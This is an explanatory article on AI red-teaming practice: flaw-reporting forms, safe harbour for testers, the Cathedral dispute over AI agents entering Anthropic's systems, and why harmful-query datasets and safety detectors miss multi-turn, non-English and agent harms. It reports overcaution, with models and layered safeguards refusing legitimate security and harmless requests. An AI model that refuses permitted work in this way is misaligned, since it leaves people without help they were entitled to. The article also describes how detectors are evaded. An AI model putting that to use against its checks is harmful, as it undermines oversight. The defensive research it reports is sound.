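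The weak point is that developers write their own cards. A company that shared Google's view of jailbreaks as a long-term problem could list them as a known issue and reject every report about them. Cattell and colleagues note that the sparse card for one of Mistral's base models would be a poor basis for the process. They suggest a "common use" clause, which would automatically bring a use into scope once enough people adopted it, but somebody would have to make developers accept it. The panel, too, works only if companies agree to let it overrule them.

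### One flaw, several companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the person who finds it has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. If the finder tells only one company, the others may stay exposed. Similarly, Google released models with a weakness that OpenAI had already fixed.

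The FLARE-AI team compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. This table shows seven of these forms, along with the one the team designed.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous? |
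|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
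| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | All of these | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Someone reporting the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 fields, often with the same information in different words. The report might still be in the wrong place, because Google sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know these channels existed. This confusion is one reason jailbreaks end up on social media. The channels also change. By May 2026, Anthropic had closed its separate disclosure programme and was sending people to its bug bounty instead.

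Longer forms can collect details that developers need to repair a flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that these include the model's version, how the reporter reached the model (through the website, say, or another company's product) and where the reporter was, because laws differ by place. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also consider it critical to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, so that they can decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

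FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If a tester finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini, for example, the tester names the two models, and the form adds their developers to a list of possible recipients, along with suitable security agencies and incident databases. The tester chooses from the list, and the system sends each chosen recipient the same machine-readable report. The tester can also download the report without sending it.

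This would save a lot of typing, but it isn't yet clear that it would get more flaws repaired. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and the team used their complaints to improve it. The team hasn't yet measured whether people report more or companies respond faster, and a form can't make a recipient reply. The team sensibly chose not to store reports centrally, because each additional recipient of a working jailbreak is another place from which it could leak. But this means the system won't accumulate a shared collection of harmful queries for detectors to learn from.

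### Terms that forbid the test

Finding a flaw usually means asking for something that the company's terms prohibit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Without a warning or a reason, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and a company may also block their credit card and email address.

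Lawsuits are a further risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get round technical protections. It is not entirely clear how these laws apply to a cleverly worded message, but when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

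Longpre and colleagues argue that this risk affects what researchers study. Some choose milder topics to stay out of trouble, and many work on models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, which they can use without an account that could be suspended. The evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues, and Longpre's team admits that it leaves out people whom the risk put off entirely. If the team is right, published collections will have the fewest examples of the dangerous queries that detectors most need, and too many attacks on downloadable models.

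"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test their systems. With a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The rules would typically require testers to report promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for a set period, usually 90 days. With a technical safe harbour, the company also agrees not to penalise the tester's account. People who test harmful queries need the second promise at least as much as the first, because a working detector will flag their queries.

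Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain protection simply by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on how people behaved, which can be checked afterwards, and malicious use would remain as punishable as before. For accounts, they suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching seems more practical for dangerous subjects, because an appeal comes too late if an attacker posing as a researcher has already obtained the answer.

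In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith. This gives little reassurance to researchers whose findings would embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw its protection at will. OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though the wording left some doubt about what it covered.

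In 2026, companies still make their strongest promises of protection to people who report security flaws. Anthropic welcomes researchers "acting in good faith" to its bug bounty and requires them to register accounts with a HackerOne email address, which should make it easier to tell them from real attackers. It doesn't reward reports that its staff can't reproduce. That rule is reasonable for software flaws but hard to meet for a jailbreak that works one time in 20. Several companies exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes, and the bounties for universal jailbreaks admit only accepted applicants. An outsider who tests a chatbot for harmful replies without an invitation therefore depends mostly on the company's tolerance.

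### Cathedral and Anthropic

A tester with permission can still end up in a dispute about what that permission covered. One example is from October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty. The case involved business systems rather than harmful queries.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic through other companies' business software, and that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything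 it had done.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports the start-up Cathedral's defence that it followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the *Washington Post*'s request. He thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

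Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break the rules and still find something important. An outsider can't settle the dispute without the logs, most of which Anthropic holds. It is also unclear how far any company can authorise an attack that runs through someone else's software. A neutral panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose would be useful, although they designed theirs to judge flaws, not the conduct of the people who report them.

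### Material that is illegal to hold

A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect testers from criminal prosecution. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, because possessing it can be a crime whether the images are real or synthetic, and whatever the reason for having them. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some countries even knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal, especially if the model makes images or video. They want governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing. The US Justice Department set a partial precedent in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a policy is easier to reverse than a statute.

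A report can also break the law if the tester attaches illegal content as evidence. Of the 12 systems that the FLARE-AI team compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this, though Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. A form that sends one report to many recipients would distribute the material to all of them, so FLARE-AI asks about illegal content at the start. It directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities and doesn't process the report further.

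Developers therefore can't use the usual cycle of attacking a model, saving its reply and training on the result for one of the worst harms. Training a detector on text queries alone avoids part of the problem, because a developer can label a request without anyone producing an image. But a detector that recognises the images needs examples that an ordinary red team can't lawfully make or keep.

### Assessors inside the companies

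In late 2026, Anthropic was one of two companies that gave selected outsiders much more access than a bug bounty does. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

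OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors don't need a safe harbour because they already have permission, but they are limited in what they can make public. When METR reported in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers at least learned that something was missing, which is more than they usually learn about a report made through a private bounty. But a few organisations chosen by the companies can't replace the many outsiders who might try something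 those organisations hadn't thought of.

### Should query collections be public?

In 2022, before Anthropic published the attacks its crowdworkers had written, Ganguli and colleagues listed the arguments for and against releasing them. Most organisations have strong reasons not to discuss their red teaming openly, and the team hoped the release would encourage more openness. They also expected others to use the data to build safety classifiers and automate attacks. Few groups could afford to collect similar data, because engineering and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times that of the crowdworkers.

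The team's first argument against release was that someone could use the conversations to train a deliberately harmful model. An independent researcher had recently trained such a model, GPT-4chan, on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. The collection might also upset readers, expose weaknesses in deployed systems or bring the company bad press. Privacy was another concern, because one cluster of 916 attacks was aimed at drawing personal information out of the models. The team filtered the data for personal information such as addresses and phone numbers and removed every match, but accepted that some might remain.

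Ganguli and colleagues judged that the benefits were probably greater, and the many safety projects that have since reused the attacks mostly support that judgment. Any harm is harder to trace, since someone who trained a malicious model on the attacks would have little reason to announce it. GPT-4chan shows that the danger is real, but also that anyone who wants an offensive model can build one without a red team's data.

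The same decision would be harder for attacks collected in 2026. The 2022 conversations consisted largely of insults, prejudice and bad advice from models with much less knowledge than today's. A file of successful attacks on a weapons detector would contain working methods for getting past it, and perhaps answers that somebody could use. Developers could publish the plain queries and withhold the replies and the jailbreak wording. That would remove most of the danger and still help developers whose detectors check only queries, but developers whose detectors check replies would lose the part they need.

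Publication also makes a collection less useful as a test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful queries that weren't in its training data, and a developer tests it on 1,000 published ones. If 300 of those were in the training data and the detector catches all of them, plus 80% of the rest, it will score 86%. This can happen by accident, because developers build training sets by merging many public sources, which may include copies of the published queries. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure could create the same problem inside a company, since Cattell and colleagues suggest adding reported examples to both the training data and the tests.

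Keeping some queries private would keep a test valid, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever runs it. An independent body could hold the private set and test every company's detector on it. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues wanted a related institution, a neutral forum for discussing what to release, because they had made their own decision "in a vacuum". The testing body would have to keep paying for new queries, because companies would learn a little more about the set from each round of testing.

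## Which harmful queries do these collections miss or mislabel?

Most public collections of harmful queries consist of single, blunt messages, usually in English. They contain far fewer examples of harm that builds up over a conversation or depends on a particular culture, or of harmful requests worded the same as legitimate ones. People who reuse the labels also sometimes disagree with the people who wrote them about what counts as harmful.

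### Who makes the collections

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse datasets for red-teaming language models. They searched public platforms for such work, identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose datasets, code and papers were most popular. Twelve of the interviewees had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

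Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and one was in high school. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The researchers also left out work on security exploits and code. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about what company red teams do, and there are too few of them to show how common any practice is. But they show how one person's idea of harm ends up in other people's datasets.

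People who reused a dataset often inherited its categories of harm. One interviewee selected mostly requests for illegal advice from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions published in 2023, because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Anyone who reused that selection would also inherit this judgment of seriousness, probably without noticing. People who built new datasets made such choices too. One team collected examples of social stigma, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

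Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, though a few had done so on other projects. One of them said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional.

### Repetition and disputed labels

Public datasets can be much less varied than their size suggests. An interviewee who had used BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, said that it listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were the same action reworded. Another interviewee found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. These are two people's impressions, but they fit other teams' reports of losing many entries when they removed duplicates.

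Repetition distorts tests as well as training. If 80 of 100 test queries are versions of one request, a detector that recognises only that request has a recall of 80%.

A third interviewee removed 100 copyright-related prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. He and another interviewee were unsure whether it is wrong for a model to supply the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Someone else, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. In such cases, whether the label is right may depend on the operator's policy.

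*HaloGuard 1.0* reviews the harmful queries that its detector appeared to miss in public tests and concludes that most were harmless queries with the wrong label. That is plausible, but checking only the detector's failures would reveal only the wrong labels that lowered its score. Some of its apparent successes may also depend on wrong labels, so a fair check would include a random sample of both failures and successes.

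### When one detector chooses the next one's examples

Some interviewees used existing detectors to pick their data. One ran OpenAI's moderation service on real conversations to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard, Meta's detector, flagged as harmful. Any attack that either detector missed was therefore left out of the data for training later detectors.

Suppose that users send 1,000 harmful queries, 900 of a familiar kind and 100 of an unfamiliar kind. The current detector catches 90% of the familiar ones and 5% of the others. If a developer builds a dataset from whatever it flags, and people remove the false alarms, the result is:

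| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries sent | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Harmful queries in the dataset | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |

The developer trains a new detector on part of this dataset and tests it on the rest. The detector now catches 95% of the familiar queries but still only 5% of the unfamiliar ones, because it had almost no examples of them to learn from. Its recall is about 94% on the test set but 86% on everything users send, where 95 of its 140 misses are unfamiliar queries. The test doesn't reveal this problem because the old detector removed nearly all the unfamiliar queries from the dataset.

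Labelling randomly chosen traffic can uncover harmful queries that the detector misses, but it is slow. If 0.04% of all queries are harmful and a tenth of those are unfamiliar, people would have to read about 25,000 random queries to find one unfamiliar harmful query. Red-teaming and user reports can turn up such queries faster, as long as nobody then filters the examples with the same detector.

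Using a detector to choose its own test data can also hide false alarms. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies attacks that make a detector flag ordinary images. The researchers kept only images that the detector already classified as safe and rewrote any prompt that set off a false alarm. This selection produced the false positive rate of 0.0% to 0.4% before the attack, so that rate doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly blocks people.

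A model that prepares the data can have the same effect as a detector. When HaloGuard's developers had language models translate harmful queries into 46 other languages, the models typically refused 5% to 20% of them, and more in languages with little training data. In a trial with Amharic, a model that checked the translations rejected 29 out of 30 accurate ones. The developers switched off that check for several African languages, because otherwise their detector would have had almost no harmful examples in those languages.

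### Queries from an unfamiliar source

Detectors usually score lower on queries from datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for a security company, measured this drop with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The detectors read the internal activity of a language model as it processed each prompt. For each dataset, Fomin trained a detector on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out.

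The detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets the detector had never seen. The detector therefore ranked about 9% of pairs in the wrong order on unseen datasets, compared with 0.4% on familiar ones.

The gap may be partly because 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate model could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

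Detection rates varied widely around the average. With its threshold at 0.5, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Copyright prompts may account for some of that gap, since a detector that has learned about crimes and jailbreaks could easily miss a request for song lyrics. But even if 100 of the 400 HarmBench prompts were about copyright and the detector missed them all, it would have caught only 57% of the rest. Reading the model's activity at a different point in the prompt raised the HarmBench figure to 65%, so the result depends on the detector's design as well as the data. Llama Guard, which Meta trained for plain harmful requests, caught 97.4% of them in the same benchmark but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

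In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten detectors on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The best performer, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones.

This comparison needs care, because the public prompts included hundreds of harmless ones, while the new prompts were nearly all labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3's score appeared to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so most of the fall came from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of harmful prompts overall, so its fall must be mostly genuine. Some of the new labels are also doubtful. One of Young's examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want a model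 to answer.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall, with one detector's F1 score dropping from perfect on a test that overlapped with public data to zero on 200 unseen prompts. But that detector was built to find prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Fomin found that a detector from the same company missed every plain harmful request. The zero score seems to come more from testing the detector on a task it wasn't built for than from a failure to generalise.

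### Other languages and cultures

Translating an English dataset gives a detector foreign words, but not the things people in another country say. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees, a South Korean researcher, said that a multilingual model isn't necessarily multicultural. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety systems miss some harms because their meaning changes in translation.

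In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five open detectors on hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that resembled hate, such as a reply quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows two of the detectors in four of the languages.

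| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard misses few harmful statements in English, but it also flags most of the harmless ones. In Arabic and Hindi, it does badly on both counts. A larger model doesn't necessarily help. The 8B Qwen3Guard was better than a much smaller version at separating hate from harmless statements that resemble it in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

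Sabadin and colleagues warn that comparing the best and worst languages exaggerates differences. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each test had 100 cases, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. The gap of nearly 70 points between English and Hindi is far too large for chance alone to explain. Sabadin and colleagues also acknowledge that both detectors were built to judge requests to an AI, not hate speech, so the error rates may differ on real queries. Two of the three authors work for a moderation company that would benefit from demand for better detectors.

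Tests closer to the detectors' purpose also show a gap between languages. Lenin and colleagues found that their multilingual detector missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Much of that test was translated, so it may not show how the detector handles the way Hindi speakers write. An early version of HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flagged harmless text. Its developers had translated only the harmful examples, so the detector learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

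*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether a separate detector caught them, but it is a reason to test each language instead of assuming English is the safest.

Labels can be unfair within English too. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so the labels were partly at fault.

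### Harm spread over many messages

A detector trained only on single messages can't learn to recognise a purpose that becomes clear only later in a conversation. One of the three interviewees who studied longer conversations said that a model may refuse an openly dangerous request but answer when the same intention emerges gradually. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a test in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

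Longer conversations are also harder to label. If a harmful purpose appears in the fifth message, labelling all five messages harmful will teach the detector to flag innocent openings, while labelling only the fifth may teach it to ignore the context that made that message harmful. Giving the whole conversation a single label avoids both problems, but the detector then has to read all of it.

Checking a conversation repeatedly also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independent of the others, a harmless 30-message conversation has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

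Training on conversations seems to help. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a detector for AI companions that judges whole dialogues. When both used the same policy, it did better than Llama Guard 3 on two outside collections of real conversations with AI companions, neither of which was used to train it.

An AI agent's actions may be harmful even when nothing the user typed is. Fomin could not test two common detectors, Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2, on attacks involving agents' tools because neither can represent the tools an agent has available. Developers have begun to build detectors for agents. *UniGuard* (2026) includes one in its comparisons, AgentDoG, which looks for risks across an agent's successive actions and the results it gets back.

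A detector that judges prompts well can still judge a model's reasoning and answers poorly. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 detectors on prompts, models' written reasoning and their final answers. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, one of the better balances between the two errors. But its F1 score, out of 100, was only 15 on the reasoning and 30 on the answers.

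### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Some queries can't be labelled correctly from their wording alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mum about "our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They found no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

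Requests for help with penetration testing have the same problem. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, handles it. Graders first score what the user asked for without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply makes a query look malicious and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, and the two scores together determine how serious the failure is. For example, supplying a working scanner for software flaws is a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named somebody to attack.

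This is a good way to label data for detectors, because a detector that reads only queries needs the first score and one that reads replies needs both. The scores don't show who the user is, though. Graders ignore claims such as being a penetration tester and score what the user requests, so an honest tester and an impostor who send the same message get the same label.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 misuse prompts on six models and had another language model judge the replies. One model with downloadable weights gave a reply that was aimed at attack and specific enough to use 44% of the time. Every closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need such tests. The low figures don't show that a model distinguishes attackers from defenders, since a model that refused every question about security would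 score zero. But Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and it writes requests on the same topic in four versions to check that a model grows more cautious as the risk rises. All 1,849 prompts were single messages, although Oathout and colleagues, who ran the study, recommend testing models as coding agents and scoring whole conversations.

An earlier study from Scale, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, shows how refusals can hinder defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the others. Some of that difference may be due to the tasks, because a student analysing malware can hardly avoid such words.

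Models refused students who said they had permission 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and repeated the requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the statements themselves were a cause. Models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. A detector could learn the same association from red-team data in which only attackers claim to have permission. The study tested old models' own refusals, not separate detectors, so the rates may be quite different today.

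### Harmless queries that detectors block

If a collection has too few harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, a detector trained on it can come to rely on individual words, as OpenAI's early detector did with black cats. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested this with harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. The false positive rate of one detector, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. Another detector, LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives, so the problem is avoidable, at least on this test.

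Published rates of over-blocking vary enormously, mainly because the harmless queries differ.

| Source | Harmless queries | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *PGuard* | Ordinary text queries | 3.7–5.1% |
| *PGuard* | Tests of harmless queries that sound harmful | 6.1–15.4% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones | 26% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 400 prompts from OR-Bench | 35% |
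| *0%, 45%, or 99%* | Deliberately difficult harmless prompts | 76–81% |

The first two rows, from *PGuard* (2026), cover several versions of one detector. Even on ordinary queries, its rates are more than 70 times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's weapons detector flags. But the weapons detector covers a much narrower subject, and a general detector can err in many more ways.

The middle rows are from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which counted any harmless prompt that went unanswered. The model behind the detector refused 8% of the matched prompts by itself, so the detector didn't cause all of the 26%. Combining safeguards makes over-blocking worse, because each one adds its own mistakes. When six other safeguards were combined without the detector, 56% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample were refused by at least one of them. One of the six,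 an added instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, would have caused nearly all of the OR-Bench refusals by itself.
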